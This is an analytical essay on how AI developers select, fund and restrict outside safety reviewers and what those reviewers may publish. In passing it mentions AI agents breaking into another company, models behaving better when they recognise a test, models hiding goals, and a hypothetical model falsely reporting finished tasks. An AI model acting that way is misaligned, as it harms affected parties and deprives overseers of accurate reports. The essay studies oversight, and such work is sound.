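Until someone runs such a test, the case for safe harbors rests mostly on the small burden they impose and on the reasonable assumption that people do less of what could get them sued or banned.

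### How outside testers can help a confidential review

The 2024 proposal covers only released systems. A tester with an ordinary account can't see an unreleased model, a training record or a research plan. A safe harbor also doesn't free an invited reviewer from a confidentiality agreement, because the developer waives only its terms of service and the agreement is a separate contract.

If an organization's staff have read a developer's confidential files and then publish an attack on the public model, the developer may claim that they used what they had read. The organization could assign confidential review and public testing to different people, but that is difficult for a small nonprofit. A safe harbor could help by stating that a past confidential review doesn't disqualify an organization from testing the public model.

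Safe harbors help confidential reviews mainly by raising the chance of exposure in the silence condition. If a reviewer has gone easy on a developer's safeguards, outside testers may break those safeguards soon after release and make the review look bad. In the earlier invented example, a 5 percent chance of exposure wasn't enough to make a reviewer with an open-ended relationship speak up. If protected testers raised that chance to 15 percent, the expected cost of exposure would be $600,000, more than the $540,000 the reviewer could lose by being candid.

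This works only for faults that people can find from outside. Testers might discover that a model gives dangerous answers, but they are unlikely to learn that the developer misdescribed how it trained the model. They also can't start until the model is in use. A successful jailbreak doesn't always contradict an earlier review, because the developer may have changed the model since then. The review should therefore identify the exact version it covers.

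Whistleblower laws protect insiders, who can report some of the faults that outside testers can't see. Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing employees who manage serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law doesn't cover outside reviewers. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect independent contractors as well as employees, though an unpaid reviewer might not count as either. An existing federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, lets any individual pass trade secrets in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, and a research plan can be dangerous without breaking any law.

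## Who chooses and pays reviewers at AI companies

Safe harbors mostly help people who test released models without an invitation. Anyone who wants to see an unreleased model or a company's internal records still needs the company's permission. Public documents from 2025 and 2026 partly show who gets that permission, who pays for the work and how much reviewers can see.

### Outside reviewers in 75 system cards

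The broadest survey is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML. It covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. It matches each of the 519 evaluations in them to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders.

Developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations themselves. Others ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from the developers they help evaluate. These organisations get most of their funding from a small group of donors, companies and governments, and that funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. The concentration isn't surprising in such a specialised field, and it doesn't show that any funder influenced a finding.

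Developers should test their own models often, so a high share of internal reviews isn't a fault in itself. A simple count also gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a two-month review.

The more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers, one said it preferred not to name its outside evaluators. OpenAI named its testers, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. A system card is also unlikely to mention a review the developer considered and then dropped.

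### Anthropic's three levels of access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six people. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

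According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, but the team can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the reviewers may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. Clubic also reports that the team keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

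Anthropic has three levels of reviewer, and METR is the only one at the highest. At the lowest level, a reviewer investigates specific questions with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and needs Anthropic's consent to publish. At the middle level, a reviewer sees more and can publish more freely. New partners start with less access so that Anthropic can check that they keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

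SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may consider giving it wider access and publication rights afterward. A trial period is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it means SecureBio is writing its review knowing that Anthropic may later move it up a level. Even if Anthropic will base that decision only on competence and discretion, SecureBio can't be sure of that. Written criteria for moving up would help, and so would having a third party apply them.

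Under a very different arrangement, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Separately, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase. Clubic reports that Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay instead.

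The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This other business could matter more than the review fee. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 a year from reviewing a developer and $5 million a year from other business with it. With the same discount factor as before, a harsh report that adds only a 2 percent chance of losing the other business has an expected cost of $900,000, which is more than the $540,000 at stake in the review itself.

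Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass, because it is so large that losing Anthropic as a client would barely affect it. It also has a reputation to protect with its other clients, which is a point in its favour under DeAngelo's theory. But the loss would matter to the staff who run the joint business, and they work for the same firm as the reviewers.

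### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's promise with a similar one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Reviewer | Team and length | Subject | Money and access |
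|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No payment; access close to an employee's |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | First phase of a five-year plan | Attacks on models, alignment, safeguards | Anthropic pays; the firms have other joint business |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Agreed list of employees to talk to |
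| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI may have missed | No payment; narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

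Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected alignment tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

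If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce can therefore take its criticism past the managers it deals with every day. Three of the five arrangements in this comparison (assignment, pooled funding and rotation) don't provide a way to do this by themselves.

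Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI before, including on training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this joint research as a foundation for the new project. That experience should help Apollo find faults sooner, but it could also make the team slower to doubt methods it helped study.

Goodfire's position is the most awkward. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

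### What happened to employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

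Suppose ten of a company's 200 researchers know about a problem. A reviewer who interviews 20 researchers at random has about a 66 percent chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the approved list leaves out all ten, the chance is zero, even if the managers who wrote the list didn't know about the problem. The rule about other employees also discourages people from speaking candidly and informally, which embedding is meant to allow.

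OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The three know the company from the inside, but they have reason to be angry with it. Transluce's statement that its access isn't comparable to an employee's is stronger evidence, because a reviewer has little reason to play down its own access.

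None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. METR and OpenAI have agreed only provisionally on a second, broader assessment.

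Reviewers also get little time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six weeks is much better than six days, but resident inspectors needed one to two years to learn a nuclear plant.

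Short pilots also mean that reviewers have to negotiate again sooner. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. Transluce may therefore have to write up its first findings while asking OpenAI for better access. The silence condition suggests that this is a bad time to make a reviewer choose between candour and future work. OpenAI could remove much of the pressure by setting the terms of the second assessment before it sees the first report.

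### The developers' reasons

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable without publishing sensitive details, so it gives evaluators deep access and asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants them to know nearly as much about its systems as it does. It also requires evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

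OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation", the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. A year later it added that embedded assessors might uncover failures it hadn't anticipated. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme also supports its commitments under a White House accord.

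These are good reasons to have reviewers, and the need for secrecy is a good reason to vet them, but none of this explains why the developer should decide when a review happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which provides for third-party evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The paper scored the framework at 25 percent on third-party replication of OpenAI's evaluations.

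### The reviewers' own rules

METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, but it does accept model access and free tokens, which work as usage credits, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its website lists 22 risk assessments and marks each as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Only three had no company involvement, all of models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR has always worked with the developer when assessing closed models such as Claude and GPT.

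METR still depends on that access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, sort such resources by who controls them. They say an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant, because a developer can't take it back, but only partly controls credits from a provider.

Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to 12 African AI evaluation projects and to joint tests by ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definitions, since they count an evaluator as independent only if it can be adversarial without risking its access. But it describes METR's position fairly well.

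AEF-1, a standard from a group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator needs:

- open-ended use of the model, and ideally access to its internals
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time to be thorough
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

Transluce will use the AEF-1 standard to document its conditions at OpenAI. Readers could then see, for example, that OpenAI decided which further requests to grant, but disclosing that constraint wouldn't remove it. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies only to evaluators who already have access, so it can't help with who gets invited.

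A group of evaluators went further in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture seems to fail this test because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. The signatories may compete with Accenture for the same work and so benefit from the rule, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets a similar limit for financial auditors.

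Apollo's experience shows how hard it can be for reviewers to hold out for better terms. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with OpenAI that had a restricted scope and an approved list of interviewees. Apollo may reasonably have decided that some access was better than none, and it secured the right to explain the limits on its work in public. But only OpenAI could offer access to its unreleased models, so Apollo could not seek better terms elsewhere.

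### Signs of dependence and signs of bias

These records show clearly that reviewers depend on developers. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the developer controls the terms whether or not it pays. But we can't tell from a list of contracts whether this dependence changes what reviewers find. To know that it softened a review, we would need to know what an independent reviewer would have written about the same material.

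A review that METR published in May 2026 is the best evidence against the simple view that AI companies capture their reviewers. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other outside reviewer.

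METR kept its place as a reviewer after giving a harsh verdict, but this is only one case. METR is also the best-known organisation in a small field, so dropping it would have attracted attention. A developer could more easily stop inviting a little-known reviewer, and outsiders might never find out.

Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others don't consider METR truly independent of Anthropic, because both have ties to the AI safety movement. A shared outlook could make METR too trusting of Anthropic's methods, but it could also make METR more worried about AI risks than an average expert, and therefore harsher. The criticism doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

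METR's work for several developers offers a limited way to look for bias. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI on different terms. Some of Gujarat's audit firms also worked under two sets of terms, but the plants were divided between those terms at random. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their models, their safeguards and the questions they have put to METR, so if METR criticises one company more, its terms of access will be only one possible reason. A back-check of each review would give much better evidence.

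### What laws and proposals require

Illinois has the strongest American law so far. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the provision that the developer must "annually retain a third party". Developers therefore hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

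By contrast, California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply to a state agency for official recognition if they show expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to use them. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The two measures could keep unqualified or compromised reviewers off the state's list, but a developer could still pick its favourite from the list or use none.

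Connecticut comes closest to outside selection. Under a pilot programme created in May 2026, the state can choose up to five organisations to assess AI systems against standards it sets. The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. More frequent reviews would give reviewers more chances to find faults, but would also make each developer a more valuable client.

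The EU's voluntary code of practice includes third-party evaluation. Under the White House accord of September 2026, which is also voluntary, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Each company has so far chosen which ones it works with.

As Kalkar et al. and Charnock et al. describe them, none of these laws, bills or agreements assigns a particular reviewer to a particular developer, pools reviewers' fees or requires rotation. Most of them specify who is qualified to review or whether a review is required, so a developer choosing among several licensed reviewers can still look for the most lenient one.

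Brundage and colleagues come closer to addressing these questions in their January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Their eight main recommendations don't include assigning auditors to companies, paying them from a pooled fund or rotating them, but one is to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, which could work much like Gujarat's back-checks.

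The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not every author endorses every claim. Ten months later, all three organisations agreed to work at OpenAI on terms they had to negotiate separately.

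## What reviewers at AI companies may publish

The agreements that let reviewers see unreleased models also limit what they can tell the public. Developers keep most of these agreements secret, but OpenAI released excerpts from some of its contracts in November 2025, and several reviewers have since described their own terms.

### OpenAI's contract terms, clause by clause

The excerpts appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and come from agreements with organisations that test models before release. OpenAI calls them illustrative. They call the reviewer "Supplier" in one place and "Researcher" in another, so they may come from more than one contract, and a particular reviewer may not have agreed to all of these terms.

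Under the first excerpt, a reviewer may publish its results if the purpose isn't commercial, if it reveals no confidential information without advance permission, and if it first submits the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". Drug companies have held the same power of approval over clinical researchers, including Betty Dong. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't limit its reasons for refusing. In the accompanying post, OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check can catch mistakes, but a developer can also call a judgement inaccurate merely because it disagrees.

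Under the same excerpt, all outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and so is any work the reviewer creates or discovers by using it. A model counts as unreleased if the general public doesn't have it on the date the reviewer proposes to publish. This test applies separately to each version and snapshot (a copy saved at one moment in the model's development).

The second excerpt defines confidential information more broadly, adding the reviewer's own work product and the terms of the agreement. It excludes information that is already public, that the reviewer already had, or that someone else was free to pass on.

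Under the last excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the reviewer must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. Results in a noncommercial publication are exempt from this duty if OpenAI approved them in writing or if they came from a publicly available version of the model.

### How one unwelcome finding would fare

Suppose a nonprofit has agreed to all of these terms. In January 2026 it tests a snapshot of an unreleased model and finds that the model often tells users it has finished a task when it hasn't. OpenAI releases a later version in March.

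The nonprofit can tell OpenAI about the problem immediately, and that may be enough if OpenAI wants to fix it. But the nonprofit can't tell anyone else in February without permission, because the finding came from an unreleased model.

The January results are still confidential after the March release because the public never received the January snapshot. The nonprofit could repeat its test on the released version, but it would still need approval to publish. If OpenAI had fixed the fault before the release, a new test would not find it, and the public wouldn't learn that OpenAI's own staff might have relied on a model that misreported its work.

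If OpenAI doesn't reply, the nonprofit can't treat its silence as written approval, and the approval requirement in the first excerpt has no expiry date. The two-year limit will have passed by January 2028, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model. OpenAI could also argue that the finding reveals a trade secret about how it trained the model, and the nonprofit might have to risk a lawsuit to learn whether that is true.

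The nonprofit may also be unable to explain why it has published nothing, because the terms are confidential except for those OpenAI has released. It could disclose the finding if a law or court required it to, but it would have to try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That exception doesn't cover voluntarily warning a regulator, though whistleblower law might protect such a warning in some cases.

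These terms mostly don't restrict the first two parts of adversarial strength, finding and reporting, but they let OpenAI decide whether a finding reaches anyone else. OpenAI hasn't always used that power to stop reviewers from publishing. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that came out after it had reviewed them. When outsiders criticised its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is useful because readers also learn about the criticism OpenAI rejected.

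### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that embedded reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what these reviewers could publish. The report relied on two anonymous sources familiar with the talks.

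These sources said the companies feared that reviewers would carry trade secrets to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having employees watch reviewers work and barring reviewers from working at two companies at once. If the second rule applied to whole organisations, it would make the silence condition worse, because an organisation that could work inside only one developer at a time would lose all its access if that developer shut it out.

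The two sources said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but one said that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have changed by 8 October. Reuters was therefore describing bargaining positions, which can be stricter than the final terms.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that reviewers it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. New firms have the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic, so the approval rule applies to the reviewers already under the most pressure to do so.

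OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that reviewers could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms are more generous than those in the 2025 excerpts, but they don't match the terms of a review that had ended two months earlier. For that review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

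The full report described weaknesses in a security system, which was a good reason to keep it private. But that doesn't explain why readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had made cuts. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future.

### What the newer agreements allow

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the best publication terms either company has announced. Clubic reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's analyses of risks, incidents or company practices. It can only require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, so it can't add a category after seeing an embarrassing finding. If METR considers the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. No independent party settles such disputes, so readers would have to decide which side to believe.

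Apollo's agreement with OpenAI instead limits the reasons for redaction. thezvi quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A limit on reasons is harder to enforce than a list of categories, because almost any serious finding about an unreleased model contains something confidential. OpenAI could nearly always cite confidentiality for a cut, and Apollo would have to guess at the real reason.

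OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo says OpenAI agreed not to hide data just for being unfavourable.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team ignored a warning during training. If Apollo finds the warning in a log, it can publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm a claim that embarrasses the company. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

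OpenAI has a fair reason to want some check, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of what happened. But asking for an attestation could expose the engineer, because Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI approved, and few of them may have known about the warning. Letting a second employee confirm the claim privately would be safer.

thezvi reports that Transluce can't share results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public, but it can take those results to the Safety and Security Committee.

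| Agreement | Can the developer block publication? | What it can keep out | What the reviewer can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Yes | Anything it doesn't approve | Not covered |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Everything beyond a summary | Sensitive parts of the summary too | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Passages in preset categories | That the cuts are excessive |
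| New firms at Anthropic | Yes | Anything it doesn't approve | Not announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not the conclusions | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | How the gaps affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | In part | Results on internal-only models | What OpenAI refused to provide |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews show how such terms work over several rounds with one company. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts it planned to make to its own risk report. METR judged them by four criteria:

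- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

The last criterion is the most useful to an outside reader, who can't tell whether a redacted sentence hides a trade secret or a weakness in the argument. In 2025 METR found that one group of redactions did matter to its assessment. The redacted text described how far Anthropic had scaled up training between models, which helped to show that Claude Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. The final report then disclosed that METR had received an estimate, but METR couldn't directly verify it.

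The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a report on sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers accepted all five redactions but made some small corrections. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, and one of those contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

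Counting redactions understates how much a company keeps secret, because the company can also leave information out of its report. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included information it had shared only in private messages. The report section that METR reviewed in May had no redactions, yet Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see.

METR published substantial disagreements with Anthropic. In the March review, it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". However, it doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch every kind of bad behaviour, because the model might recognise a test and behave better during it. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from those tests. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion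 if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The May review examined Anthropic's evidence more closely. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40 percent chance would have given the same answer as one who saw a 1 percent chance. Five employees at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that one of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, although Anthropic had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It wrote that it would probably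 have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

METR's 2025 review showed readers only the final text, but in 2026 METR published two versions of each review, one of the report as it first received it and one that took account of Anthropic's changes. This lets anyone check whether a removed criticism had a good answer. For the March review, METR also listed every issue it had removed from the second version (two significant and six minor) and recommended that people read the first.

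METR disclosed in both reviews that Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, while the process was still a pilot, could veto publication altogether. Anthropic's check led to only one change, in March, when METR reworded a minor issue that revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model. METR said it wanted to remove the general veto, and the October agreement did so for its embedded team.

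Throughout each review, Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the review was under way. That made the veto less dangerous, because outsiders would have noticed if no report had followed.

METR used a similar division of powers for a report on several companies. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but had "no editorial control", according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement. In the public version, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

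When METR published the first of these reviews, it warned that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the process. Publication rights can't fix this, because a reviewer that is given false answers can be misled and then publish misleading findings.

### The Hugging Face report

In August 2026, METR and Redwood published their investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. According to Reuters, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

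Critics on AI safety forums objected that the investigators could examine only one week of the agents' activity and had to answer a fixed list of questions. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. OpenAI did let the investigators return twice after a planned two-day visit, and on the last visit it supplied more complete records after they had pointed out gaps. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

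The two groups also admitted, unusually, that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

In the silence condition, a reviewer holds back to protect its own income or access. METR and Redwood worried instead about whether anyone would be allowed to investigate the next incident. A reviewer with secure funding and no wish to return could soften a report for the same reason, so neither a pooled fund nor a term limit would remove this pressure. A legal duty to allow an investigation after a serious incident would remove it, because the developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by refusing all investigators next time.

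The admission shows that a reviewer can hold back before the developer asks for any cuts, and that a list of redactions would not reveal this. It doesn't show how much the report changed. The investigators might have adjusted a few adjectives or left out a pointed comparison.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who was METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him in person it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him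 because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang didn't describe such a conversation in her public post, but warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

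OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), but it hasn't said publicly what else happened.

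Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons to withhold details about former employees, and the three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. Both accounts could also be partly true. Someone whose job is to answer an investigator's questions may break an information rule by answering them, especially if the rule is unclear. The three asked OpenAI to set out exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and a research leader there told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with their letter's recommendations.

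Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. METR signed a new agreement with OpenAI in November.

Their warning about a chilling effect is harder to check. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and doesn't know which conversations, may say as little as possible. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified. METR's interviews at Anthropic relied partly on volunteers, and few people may volunteer at a company where they aren't sure what they can safely say.

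OpenAI's list of approved interviewees may partly solve this problem, because people on it know they have permission to talk. They still need to know which subjects are safe.

### Criticism that nobody can count

In published reviews, METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had misreported a survey. Anthropic could have vetoed both statements at the time but did not, which is evidence that developers do not suppress everything unwelcome.

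But in all three reviews it published between October 2025 and May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low, and it rated no issue as critical. These reviews therefore can't show whether a company would let a reviewer publish a verdict that a model is too dangerous to use. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, according to METR's *Updates*, and its embedded team now has the right to publish such a verdict.

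Anthropic also chose to publish long risk reports and invite criticism of them. A developer with more to hide might never commission a review, or might announce one only after seeing the result.

Comparing private reports with their public versions could measure part of what the public versions leave out. OpenAI and the reviewers have both the 61-page report on its monitoring system and the public summary, and METR wrote private reports for four companies. In each case, a trusted third party could read both versions and publish only how many serious findings the private version contained and how many of those were made public. This would still miss anything the reviewers had softened before they wrote the private version.
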